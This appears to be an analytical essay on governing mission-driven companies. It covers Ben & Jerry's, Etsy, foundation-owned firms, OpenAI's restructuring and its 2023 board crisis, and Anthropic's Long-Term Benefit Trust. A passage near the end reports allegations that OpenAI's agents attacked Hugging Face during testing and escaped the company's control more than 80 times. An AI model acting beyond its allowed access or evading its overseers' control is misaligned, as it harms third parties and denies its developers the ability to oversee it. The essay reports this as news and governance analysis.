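By the end of 2025 Unilever had spun off its ice cream brands as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum introduced a nine-year term limit that counted past service, which forced out Mittal and two other Ben & Jerry's directors. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct, leaving only the two the parent company had appointed. According to Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, the parent company also fired the brand's chief executive, and Greenfield quit the business. In early 2026 the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the term limit and the code. Even if they win, the episode shows that an owner can remove supposedly irremovable directors before a court decides whether the removal is allowed.

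### Can guardians resist the money?

The directors of Ben & Jerry's fought their owner, but the more common worry is that guardians will give in. Hart and Zingales use the term "amoral drift" for the tendency of mission-led companies to slide towards ordinary profit-seeking, and explain how it can happen even if most shareholders care about the mission.

Suppose a company with 10 million shares stays out of a harmful line of business. A bidder who plans to enter that business offers shareholders $10 a share more than the shares are worth, a total premium of $100m. The business would do $500m of harm to the public. A shareholder with 100 shares would gain $1,000 by accepting. If she thinks her shares have a one-in-a-million chance of deciding the outcome, she may feel responsible for only $500 of the harm, so she sells. Other shareholders reason the same way, and the bid succeeds although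 the harm is five times the gain. A board that expects this may enter the harmful business itself to keep the share price high and avoid a takeover.

Investors changed Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, without a takeover bid or a vote on its mission. Etsy had been a certified B Corp since 2012, which meant that the non-profit B Lab approved of its social and environmental practices. It listed on Nasdaq in April 2015 at $16 a share, but by the spring of 2017 the price was well below that. Black-and-White Capital, a hedge fund with about 2% of the shares, publicly demanded lower costs and asked the board to consider selling the company. In May the board replaced the chief executive, Chad Dickerson, with Josh Silverman, and Etsy cut about a fifth of its staff over the following months. Etsy had to become a public benefit corporation to remain certified, but in November 2017 it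 said it would let the certification lapse instead.

Etsy's shareholders benefited from the change, as the share price rose more than twentyfold by late 2021 before losing most of that gain. Sellers bore some of the cost. Etsy raised its fee on each sale from 3.5% to 5% in 2018 and to 6.5% in 2022, when thousands of sellers went on strike. Some of the job cuts may have been sensible anyway, since a mission-led company can also be wasteful. An investor with 2% of the shares couldn't have outvoted the other shareholders, so the board presumably gave way because it agreed with the criticism or feared that larger shareholders would.

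An AI company can protect itself from a hedge fund by limiting shareholders' votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, argues that OpenAI and Anthropic did this but remained exposed to pressure for profit because they paid employees and technology suppliers partly in shares. These "superstakeholders", as the chapter calls them, want profit as much as ordinary shareholders do, and they can also cripple the company by resigning or withholding computing power. Investors valued OpenAI at $80bn by February 2024, up from $29bn a year earlier, so its employees had a lot to lose when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023.

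One remedy discussed in the chapter is to tie employees' shares to safety. A company could promise each employee a number of shares after three years, and hand over fewer if its models caused accidents. But the people who measured safety would control everybody's pay, and a board that had begun to drift from the mission could set easy targets. A researcher's work today might also contribute to a disaster in ten years, after the company had handed over the shares.

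A company could also borrow money on terms that make it expensive to abandon the mission, then use the cash to pay staff and suppliers. The lenders would accept a low interest rate, and their loan would turn into shares if the founders dropped the mission. Suppose a company's shares are worth $10bn, and it has borrowed $500m from lenders who would receive a tenth of the company. If it drops its mission, the debt disappears and the shares are worth $10.5bn in total, but the existing owners hold only nine-tenths of them, or $9.45bn, so they lose $550m. Employees who own shares would bear part of this loss, giving them a reason to defend the mission.

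This commitment device needs lenders who will accept a poor return for the public's sake. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* concedes that there are few such lenders and concludes that drift "may still be inevitable". Tallarita (2024), in *Who Will Enforce AI's Social Purpose*, takes Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI as evidence that it is hard for founders to commit a company to an enforceable social purpose. He warns that governments could make a fatal mistake by relying on AI companies to regulate themselves.

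### Can guardians do too much?

Ben & Jerry's is Fried and Reiter's main example of guardians doing too much. They define "Ben & Jerry's risk" as the risk that guardians harm investors and also defeat their own mission. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors dismissed Altman partly over safety, but he returned and most of them left. In Gioino's article, Fried calls Unilever's deal with Ben & Jerry's "an ill-considered arrangement". He argues that founders designing a board should imagine less congenial successors, because the structure has to work for decades.

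The evidence that the Ben & Jerry's directors cost investors billions is weak. Fried and Reiter report that Unilever lost almost $10bn of market value around the time of the announcement, but also that it published disappointing results that week. The headline of the news report they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices. They add that Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement the following year. He had other problems by then, including a failed £50bn bid for GSK's consumer health business. That bid sent Unilever's shares down about 7% in a day in January 2022, so a board that answered to shareholders also cost them money.

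The directors lost the dispute over Zinger's licence, but they did achieve some of what they wanted. They won promises worth at least $25m to Palestinian farmers and human rights groups, though they allege that Unilever later broke some of those promises. Fried and Reiter count this as a cost that the directors imposed on investors by abusing their position, while the directors presumably saw it as part of their mission.

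The case also fits the theory that guardians are too weak. The independent directors were secure in their seats for two decades, but Unilever controlled the chief executive, the website and the money, and it gave Zinger the brand in Israel over their objections. If the directors had held a clear veto over such transfers, his licence would probably have expired. People who think the directors did too much will want guardians to be easier to remove, while those who think they had too little power will want to give them more control over the company's assets. We can't tell from the Ben & Jerry's case which change would have worked better.

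Fried and Reiter find only three companies that have ever combined profit-seeking investors with guardians whose mission conflicts sharply with profit. Investors couldn't remove the guardians at Ben & Jerry's or OpenAI, and both companies had a public crisis. Anthropic, which has an investor failsafe, had not had a crisis when they wrote in May 2026. Two cases are too few to show that most companies like Ben & Jerry's and OpenAI have a crisis. If only half of them ever did, we would still expect to see two out of two a quarter of the time, and if only three in ten did, 9% of the time.

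The lack of conflict at Anthropic doesn't show that its failsafe works either. Its trust was less than three years old in May 2026, and Ben & Jerry's board looked successful for far longer before the dispute over Israel. Fried tells Gioino that other companies might copy Anthropic's structure if it works for 10 or 15 years. Gioino adds that Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, didn't set up guardians at the companies they founded after leaving OpenAI. This suggests that guardians are unpopular with founders or their investors, but not that they are bad for safety.

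These few cases support only modest conclusions. Guardians can fail by being reckless as well as by being timid, and their legal right to make a decision is of little use if the owner or the staff can reverse it. Before confronting investors, guardians need to know who controls the people, money and assets they would depend on to win.

### Companies that foundations control

The record is much longer for companies controlled by foundations. In Denmark, many founders have left a controlling stake in their business to a foundation. Steen Thomsen of Copenhagen Business School and Caspar Rose found in *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (2004) that foundation-owned companies listed in Copenhagen did no worse than other listed companies. An economist might have expected the foundation-owned companies to be badly run, since nobody at the foundation gets rich if the business does well.

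In *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), Thomsen and colleagues found that foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, borrowed less and survived longer than other companies. An often-quoted figure from this research is that about 60% of foundation-owned companies survive for 40 years, compared with about 10% of others. Many of these companies were already strong when a foundation received them, because a founder whose business is failing has little to leave to a foundation. This probably explains part of the gap.

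Foundations can also be demanding owners. The Novo Nordisk Foundation controls the drug maker Novo Nordisk with about 28% of the shares and 77% of the votes. In May 2025, after the share price more than halved in a year, the company announced that its chief executive would leave. The company's chair and six other independent directors later left after disagreeing with the foundation over how quickly to change the board. That November, the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of the company. The foundation wanted a stronger business, and there was no suggestion that the company had become too profitable for the public's good.

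Earlier research gives some reason to doubt that one person should chair both boards. Hansmann and Thomsen's *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (2021) found that foundation-owned companies performed better when there was more distance between the foundation and the people running the business.

A charitable trust that supports a school holds about 80% of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker. The trust's interests mostly match those of other shareholders, but not always those of the local community. In July 2002 the trustees announced that they might sell the company so the school would no longer depend on one business, and the shares rose from $62.50 to $78.30. Pennsylvania's attorney general, who was running for governor, went to court to protect the local community. The trustees abandoned the sale, and the shares fell to $65. In *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and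 Corporate Control* (2008), Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7bn. A public official with power over a charity can use that power to protect local jobs as well as the charity's purpose. This matters for OpenAI because two attorneys general supervise its non-profit.

Fried and Reiter think Hershey and Novo Nordisk offer little reassurance about AI companies, because the bodies that control these two companies need profit to carry out their purposes. The Hershey trust needs money for its school. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's stated purposes are to provide a stable basis for the business and to support medical research, diabetes hospitals, and scientific, humanitarian and social causes. If Novo Nordisk pays out an extra $1bn, the foundation receives about $280m to spend on these purposes.

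OpenAI's non-profit also benefits from profit. It owned 26% of the business after the 2025 restructuring, so it would receive about $260m from the same $1bn payment. But its purpose is to ensure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. If the model that earned the money also did $5bn of damage to other people, the non-profit would be further from its goal even after spending its share well. A foundation with a narrower purpose doesn't have to count such damage against its goal. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, funds scientific research with money from beer, and that purpose gives it no reason to want people to drink less.

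Fried and Reiter may overstate the contrast. The Novo Nordisk Foundation has humanitarian aims, and cheaper insulin would serve some of them while reducing profit. But the foundation can also pursue those aims by giving away money the company has earned. An AI company can't always make up for harm by giving money away later.

The Danish companies are therefore good evidence that an owner can be patient for decades and still run a profitable business, but they seldom had to give up profit permanently. An AI company with an equally patient owner might invest wisely in research for forty years and still release a dangerous model if the owner thought the profits would pay for enough good elsewhere.

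## What became of OpenAI's founding promises?

A non-profit has controlled OpenAI since 2015. The Danish foundations inherited established companies with steady profits, but OpenAI's non-profit had to build a company in an unusually expensive industry, and it gave up or rewrote most of its original promises in the process.

### A laboratory without investors

Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI as a charity that would develop AI for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI planned to benefit society by making its findings public and royalty-free, according to The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely’ from its mission*. The Los Angeles Times' *Coalition urges California attorney general to halt OpenAI’s for-profit transition* (2025) reports that Altman has since said OpenAI originally had no plans for a product,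 only for research papers.

A charity can do without a financial return only while its donors cover its costs. OpenAI's founders announced $1bn of pledges, but OpenAI says it received only about $130m in donations. Altman says they knew computing would matter and "still really underestimated" how much of it they would need.

OpenAI also became less open. In 2018 it warned that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. When it released GPT-4 in 2023, it didn't disclose the model's size or training methods, citing both competition and safety. It has since released some models that anyone can download, but not its most capable ones.

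### The promise to help a rival

OpenAI published its Charter, a short statement of principles, in 2018. In it, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and that it would act to minimise conflicts of interest among its staff and backers. It also promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It suggested that this promise would typically take effect when the other project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

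This promise addresses the race that Armstrong and colleagues modelled, because a company that would rather help a careful rival than beat it has much less reason to hurry.

However, OpenAI decides for itself whether a rival is careful enough and close enough to AGI. When the leading companies are only a few months apart, each can believe that it is ahead, so the condition may never be met in a close race, where the promise would matter most. Two large competitors that joined forces might also break competition law. OpenAI came nearest to such a step in November 2023, when its directors approached Anthropic about a merger and Amodei declined, as Reuters reported at the time. But the directors did so because their own company was in crisis, and nobody suggested that Anthropic was about to build AGI.

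### The capped-profit company

In 2019 the non-profit's directors moved the staff and the business into a new for-profit subsidiary so that Microsoft could invest $1bn. Investors and employees could earn profits up to a fixed multiple of what they had put in, and everything above this profit cap would go to the non-profit. Microsoft later raised its commitment to as much as $13bn. It held 49% of the subsidiary by 2023 but had no seat on the non-profit's board.

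Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI dropped the words about financial return from its mission when it made this change, but not everywhere at once, since The Conversation found them in its mission statement as late as 2023. Under the new arrangement, OpenAI was no longer independent of investors, but the non-profit remained in charge of them. The subsidiary's investors had agreed in writing that the mission came before profit, and the directors who ran it had no apparent duty except to pursue that mission.

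### Why the board lost in November 2023

The non-profit's board had six members in November 2023. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, worked at the company. The other three were Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University, Adam D'Angelo, a former Facebook executive, and Tasha McCauley, a scientist at the RAND Corporation. On 17 November, Sutskever and these three outsiders dismissed Altman as chief executive and director. Investors had no vote that could stop them. Five days later Altman was back as chief executive, and D'Angelo was the only one of the four still on the board.

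The directors gave Microsoft a few minutes' notice before firing Altman. They named Mira Murati, the technology chief, as interim chief executive, and Brockman resigned the same day. Over the weekend Microsoft, the investment firm Thrive Capital and OpenAI's managers pressed for Altman's return. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it "cannot be your duty to allow the company to die". One of them answered that "the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission".

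On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that removing Altman was the only way to defend the mission. Microsoft responded by announcing that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there, together with colleagues. On Monday, by Fried and Reiter's count, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them to Microsoft unless the board resigned. The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal.

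The threat worked because almost everything that made OpenAI valuable could move. Its employees held its knowledge and were free to resign. Its models ran on Microsoft's computers, and Microsoft had a licence to its technology. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in an interview that week that his company had the rights and the capability to carry on without OpenAI. The directors could soon have been left controlling a legal entity with few staff and uncertain access to funding and computing power.

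Microsoft also reduced the financial risk of leaving by offering to match employees' pay. A hypothetical employee holds shares worth $2m if the company survives and nothing if most of her colleagues leave. If she stays while the others leave, she loses both the $2m and her colleagues. If she signs the letter, she may help bring Altman back and save her shares, and she has a job at Microsoft if that fails. She would support the board only if she thought it was right and expected most of her colleagues to support it too. Each new signature therefore made the next one easier. Many employees had an immediate reason to care about their shares, because Thrive was about to lead a purchase of staff shares that valued OpenAI at $86bn, and the crisis put the sale in doubt.

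The directors could still have let the company collapse rather than give in. But the same people would probably have built the same technology at Microsoft, where no non-profit board could stop them. The director who said that destroying OpenAI could serve its mission may have been right in principle, but it would have done so only if the technology had disappeared too.

The board explained publicly that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Toner later gave examples. She said the directors learned from Twitter that OpenAI had launched ChatGPT, that Altman hadn't told them he owned the company's start-up fund, and that he gave them inaccurate information about safety procedures several times. She also said he tried to have her removed from the board after she co-wrote a paper that criticised OpenAI's approach to safety and praised Anthropic's.

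Critics say the board gave no such examples when they might have persuaded someone. Employees heard one vague sentence about a popular chief executive, just before they expected to sell their shares. The board hadn't secured the support of Microsoft or Murati, and within three days it had lost the support of one of its own members. Shear said publicly that the board hadn't dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, which agreed in March 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI didn't publish the full report.

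The two accounts are closer than they look. A non-profit board relies on the chief executive to tell it what the company is building and how dangerous it is, so directors who can't trust him can't do their job, even if they don't object to any particular product. The critics have a stronger case about how the directors handled the dismissal. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman but hadn't prepared for opposition from people who could make that power useless.

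### The attempt to end non-profit control

Less than a year later, OpenAI accepted money on terms that pushed it to change its structure. The $6.6bn it raised from investors in October 2024 would turn into debt if it didn't convert to a more conventional company within two years. SoftBank, the Japanese group that led a $40bn round in March 2025, could reduce its investment if OpenAI hadn't changed its structure by the end of that year. These terms were commitment devices of a sort, but they made it expensive for OpenAI to keep its original structure.

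In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its business would become a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit held a large stake but not control. It said investors at this scale needed "conventional equity and less structural bespokeness". It also argued the change would help the non-profit, because the existing structure didn't let it "easily do more than control the for-profit", according to Engadget's *OpenAI’s new for-profit plan leaves many unanswered questions*. A non-profit with a valuable stake could pay for hospitals or research.

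But the non-profit could stop a dangerous product only if it kept control. More than 50 Californian non-profits, foundations and labour groups asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate. They wrote that the plan would hand AI's benefits to "a handful of corporate investors and high-level employees". In February 2025 Musk offered $97.4bn for the non-profit's assets, and OpenAI rejected the offer. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had opened a review in October 2024, and OpenAI couldn't safely go ahead if she or Bonta objected.

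In May 2025 OpenAI announced that its non-profit would keep control after all, a decision it attributed to conversations with civic leaders and the attorneys general of California and Delaware. It still planned to remove the profit cap.

Law professors asked what "control" would mean. Michael Dorff of UCLA told Engadget that a non-profit holding most of the ordinary shares would have control only "for a while", because the company could issue new ones. Control would last longer if the non-profit held a special class of shares with the right to elect the board, and OpenAI chose this method. SoftBank completed its investment two months after the reorganisation, so it was evidently willing to accept non-profit control, at least once the profit cap was gone. Perhaps it thought this control was unlikely to cost it much money.

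### Who controls OpenAI now

Both attorneys general cleared the reorganisation in October 2025. The non-profit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation holds shares called Class N, which carry most of its power:

| Decision | Who can make it |
|---|---|
| Choose the company's directors | The Foundation's board |
| Remove the company's directors | The Foundation's board. Holders of two-thirds of the other shareholders' votes can also remove up to a third of the board in any 12 months, but the Foundation chooses the replacements |
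| Change the mission, sell the company or create most kinds of new voting shares | The company, with the Foundation's written consent |
| Release a model | The company, unless the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee blocks it |
| Give up the Class N shares | The Foundation's board |

The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). It can do so even when a model's measured risk is low enough for release under OpenAI's rules. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and see everything its directors see. A contract between the Foundation and the company also gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security.

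The company's directors must decide questions of safety and security on the mission alone, and "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". This is much stricter than the ordinary balancing rule for public benefit corporations. In the earlier example, where a dangerous model earned $3bn a year, OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the $3bn, and shareholders couldn't successfully sue them for doing so.

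However, a rule that excludes profit doesn't require caution. A director who wants to release the model can argue that people need it, or that a less careful rival will fill the gap, and both arguments are about the mission. The rule also applies only if the directors recognise that a decision is about safety. Anything the committee decides counts as a safety decision, but if the committee didn't take up a faster training schedule, the company could treat it as an ordinary business matter.

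The mission-only rule still matters more than a wording change that drew more attention. In its tax filing for 2024, OpenAI deleted "safely" from its description of its mission, and critics took this as a sign of its priorities. But the company's legal charter still mentions efforts "to safely develop and distribute" the technology, and the deleted word never bound directors in the way the mission-only rule does.

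OpenAI also made promises to the states. In its memorandum with the California Department of Justice (2025), it agreed to publish an annual report on its progress towards its mission, which is more than Delaware law requires. Senior company staff must be available to meet Attorney General Bonta's office every quarter, and some of the Foundation's directors twice a year. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the company, a weakening of its Class N rights or a move out of California. A San Francisco court hears any dispute, and neither side can end the agreement alone. Bonta's summary, in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), lists OpenAI's promise to stay in California alongside safety and the protection of charitable assets.

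If the Foundation decided to give up its Class N shares, Bonta would get three weeks' notice. He could use that time to go to court or try to persuade the Foundation to stop, but he could not veto the decision. Jennings is also entitled to advance notice of significant changes. Under Delaware law she represents the people a charity is meant to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity.

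The overlap between the two boards is a more immediate weakness, because the same people can be responsible for both the Foundation's mission and the company's finances. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year, counts 11 Foundation directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before OpenAI's deadline for adding a second such director. California's text calls for a "current" director to serve only on the Foundation's board, which could have meant moving an existing member off the company's board, but *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano's appointment was enough.

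Those critics also point to financial ties. Citing documents from Musk's lawsuit and press reports, they say Altman holds over $2bn of stakes in about nine companies that do business with OpenAI. He, Brockman and D'Angelo all own shares in Cerebras, a chip company with which OpenAI signed a $20bn contract. These shareholdings don't prove that the contract was bad. But most of OpenAI's directors must be independent, and under the agreement its board decides which of them are.

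The agreement gives the Safety and Security Committee authority and lets the Foundation use the company's staff and technology free of charge, but it sets no level of staffing. The critics therefore overstate its terms when they write that it requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly. Their underlying worry still stands, since a few part-time directors may struggle to check the work of thousands of engineers.

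### What the non-profit gave up with the profit cap

The profit cap and the Foundation's stake give the non-profit money in different circumstances. In a hypothetical case, investors and employees are entitled to $500bn in total before they reach their caps. They collect that money first under the old structure, and the non-profit gets whatever is left. Under the new structure, the Foundation gets 26% of everything.

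| Value of the company | Non-profit's share under the cap | Foundation's share at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $400bn | Nothing | $104bn |
| $676bn | $176bn | $176bn |
| $1tn | $500bn | $260bn |
| $5tn | $4.5tn | $1.3tn |

With these numbers, the non-profit does better under the new structure only if the company is worth less than about $676bn. If the only possible outcomes were $400bn and $5tn, the old structure would be better for the non-profit on average as long as the chance of the larger outcome was above about 3%. OpenAI kept the details of the caps private, so outsiders can't work out the real break-even point. Investors valued the company at $852bn in March 2026.

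OpenAI created the profit cap for the unlikely case in which AGI brought in more money than any company had ever earned, and the public now loses most in that case. The Foundation has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. This would recover part of the loss, but OpenAI hasn't said how many shares the warrant covers.

OpenAI's caps on investors' profits were already weaker than they looked, because The Economist reported in 2023 that they would rise by 20% a year from 2025. At that rate, a $100bn cap would grow to about $619bn in ten years.

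The cap could also have distorted the non-profit's judgement. Suppose a company worth $400bn can take a gamble with an even chance of leaving it worth $800bn or nothing. Under the cap, the non-profit gets nothing if the company doesn't gamble and $150bn on average if it does. With a 26% stake, the non-profit's expected payout is $104bn either way. Being paid last gives a charity a reason to favour risk, which is undesirable in a body that is supposed to prevent disasters.

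On the other hand, the cap left investors with less to gain from extreme growth. Once the company was worth $500bn in the example, they would have had no financial reason to push for a dangerous model that would make it worth $5tn. Now they and the employees receive 74 cents of every extra dollar. The best argument for removing the cap is that investors wouldn't have invested enough with it in place, and a large share of a small company might be worth less to the nonprofit than 26% of a big one. That is plausible, given the terms investors demanded in 2024, but investors seeking a better deal would say they needed the cap removed even if they were willing to invest with it.

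### What the Foundation owns and spends

The Foundation's 26% stake has probably shrunk. If the $852bn valuation included the $122bn that investors had just put in, and their new shares diluted existing shareholders equally, the Foundation was left with about 22%, worth around $190bn. This doesn't weaken its control, which depends on the Class N shares.

When the reorganisation closed, the Foundation pledged $25bn, with no deadline, for health, curing diseases and making society more resilient to AI. Castanet's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* reports part of this pledge. The Foundation's first large round of grants, in December 2025, came to $40.5m for 208 non-profits. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1bn over the following year.

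A billion dollars is a lot for a charity to give away, but it is about half a percent of the Foundation's $190bn. American private foundations must generally spend about 5% of their assets each year, and at that rate the Foundation would spend $9.5bn. Most of its wealth is in shares that are hard to sell while OpenAI is private, which gives it a reason to want a stock market listing. OpenAI filed confidentially for one in June 2026, according to Lyn (2026), in *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general*, before Altman postponed the listing until after the end of the year.

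### Who has tried to enforce the promises

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, withdrew the case and filed a similar one that August. He argued that the company had betrayed its purpose as a charity by taking billions from Microsoft and planning to become a for-profit business. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Calls For Investigation Into Musk By California, Delaware* reports that he wanted up to $134bn from OpenAI and Microsoft. Shortly before the trial, Kwon wrote to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, saying the case could undermine the agreements they had just reached and asking them to investigate Musk for anti-competitive behaviour.

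Musk was poorly placed to represent the public's interest. He owned a competing AI company that had dropped its own public benefit status, and he had tried to buy the assets he said he was protecting. The jury's verdict against him in May 2026 means that he didn't prove a claim of his own, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI kept its promises to everyone else.

The attorneys general became more active after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Baker (2026) reports in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware has served the company with an investigative subpoena. On 16 November, California sued the company and the Foundation. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta blames the attack on a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development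 over safety and accountability". He says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and hand over any profits from the risky ones, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has tested his allegations yet. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, an OpenAI spokesman says the company has cooperated and objects that the state is singling it out for a problem every major AI company has found.

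Bonta brought the case under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws, so he didn't need to prove that OpenAI had broken the 2025 agreement. But some of his allegations concern promises it made there. For example, he says the company answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, although it had agreed to keep his office informed about its operations. Neither side appears to have asked to change the agreement.

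The Hugging Face attack also exposed a limit of the Safety and Security Committee, which can't block something that the company's own managers haven't noticed. The committee is best known for its power to stop a release, and the attack happened during internal testing. Its approval right may well extend to testing, but California alleges that OpenAI learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told the company.

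### Which promises survive

| Promise | Does it survive? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom from the need for a financial return (2015) | No | OpenAI depends on investors who expect a profit |
| Publishing its research freely (2015) | Hardly | It keeps the details of its best models secret |
| Helping a careful rival that is close to AGI (2018) | In wording only | OpenAI must keep publishing the Charter, but it alone decides when the clause applies |
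| Minimising conflicts of interest (2018) | Mostly in wording | It has policies and independent committees, but nine directors sit on both boards |
| Putting the mission before profit (2019) | In substance for safety questions, at least in law | On other questions, directors may balance the mission against profit |
| Giving all profit above a cap to the non-profit (2019) | No | The Foundation has an ordinary stake and a warrant instead |
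| Control by the non-profit (2015) | In law | The Foundation still appoints every director |

OpenAI also gave up part of a related protection. Its non-profit board once had the sole right to declare that the company had built AGI, a declaration that would have effectively ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology. Under the October 2025 deal, an independent panel had to verify any such declaration, and Microsoft kept some rights to OpenAI's products until 2032 even if the panel confirmed it.

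The last row of the table is the most disputed. Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the non-profit's control is "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Fried and Reiter, by contrast, think the Foundation's directors are about as powerful and unaccountable as the board that dismissed Altman, and could cause another crisis.

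The events of November 2023 give each side some support. The board tried to impose its judgement on the business, but it failed. The 2025 agreement strengthened legal powers that were already strong but did little about why those powers had failed. Employees can still leave, and their shares are worth far more than in 2023. OpenAI now buys computing power from several suppliers, so Microsoft has less hold over it, but OpenAI also needs much more money from investors.

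One advantage the Safety and Security Committee has over the old board is that it can stop a single model without dismissing a popular chief executive, and employees are less likely to resign over a delayed product than over a leader's dismissal. OpenAI paused some training and held back a model in 2026, but outsiders can't tell whether the committee forced it to. Better evidence of the committee's power would be a case in which it blocked a profitable model that managers wanted to release, and the company obeyed.

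## How is Anthropic's mission protected now that it is listed?

Anthropic has no non-profit parent and relies instead on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, announced in September 2023, whose trustees elect some of its directors. When the company listed in November 2026, its founders gained a guaranteed majority of ordinary shareholder votes. Investors can now do very little to change Anthropic's direction, so its mission depends mainly on the trustees, the founders, and what would happen if they disagreed.

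### The trust as Anthropic designed it

In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic described a body of five trustees who had no financial interest in the company and had experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so investors can't vote them out. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year-long search. One was Paul Christiano, who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Another, Jason Matheny, ran the RAND Corporation, and the other three ran charities.

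The trustees' Class T shares let them elect and remove some of the directors. That number was to rise as time passed and the company raised more money, giving them a majority of the board within four years at most. Anthropic also had to notify them of certain actions that could significantly change the company. It expected them to stay out of ordinary business and concentrate on extreme risks, for example by making sure managers had good reason to test new models for catastrophic dangers rather than rush to be first.

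Anthropic wrote an earlier version of the trust into its 2021 investment documents, so most of its investors knew about the plan before they invested. It phased in the trustees' power because it thought a young company works best with few people to consult. It also gave its newer investors a board seat of their own.

Anthropic included the investor failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of shareholders overrule the trustees, because it thought people rarely get something like this right on the first try. Trustees who pick their own successors could become careless or eccentric, and without a failsafe nobody else could correct them. The required majority was to grow with the trustees' power, because by then the company would have had more time to find mistakes and the stakes would be higher. Morley and colleagues add that a firm commitment matters more as the technology becomes more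 powerful.

### Is the trust powerless?

Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran a website that tracked AI companies' safety practices, argued in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* (2024) that Anthropic had not shown that the trustees could do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had disclosed that the failsafe existed, but not how large a majority it required.

If removing the trustees took 90% of the votes, founders and staff with just over 10% could block it. If it took 60%, a handful of large investors might be able to remove them. Stein-Perlman complained that outsiders were being asked to trust a safeguard without knowing how easily investors could disable it, though he didn't claim to know that the trust was powerless.

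He later read Anthropic's certificate of incorporation, the company's legal charter, and found it more reassuring. In *Anthropic's certificate of incorporation*, he concludes that the Class T shares would exist forever unless the trustees agreed to convert them, and that Anthropic couldn't take away the trustees' power until then. He thought this protection was so strong that he doubted his own reading. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, on his website AI Lab Watch, adds that changing this part of the charter required approval from 75% of the board and a large shareholder vote, so two directors on a board of seven could block a change.

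However, the failsafe doesn't have to be in the charter. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) examined the charter in force in early October 2026 and found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. This fits Delaware law, under which shareholders can't amend a charter to remove a class's special rights unless that class agrees. The blogger concluded that the failsafe must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. The trust also appeared to be a party to an unpublished voting agreement, which might limit whom it can elect.

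### Filling the seats

The trustees were slow to use their power to elect directors. They were due to elect their first in 2023, but Jay Kreps, a co-founder of the software company Confluent, didn't join the board until May 2024. Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, followed a year later. Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, joined in February 2026, and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis, joined in April.

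When Narasimhan joined the board, Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust now held a majority. Kingston, a business ethics professor, asks whether Anthropic kept its promise to reach this point by September 2027 and answers "Kinda". However, Anthropic hadn't mentioned the trust when it announced Liddell's appointment. The trust had a majority only if it had appointed him, and loops infers that it did, based on who held the other seats.

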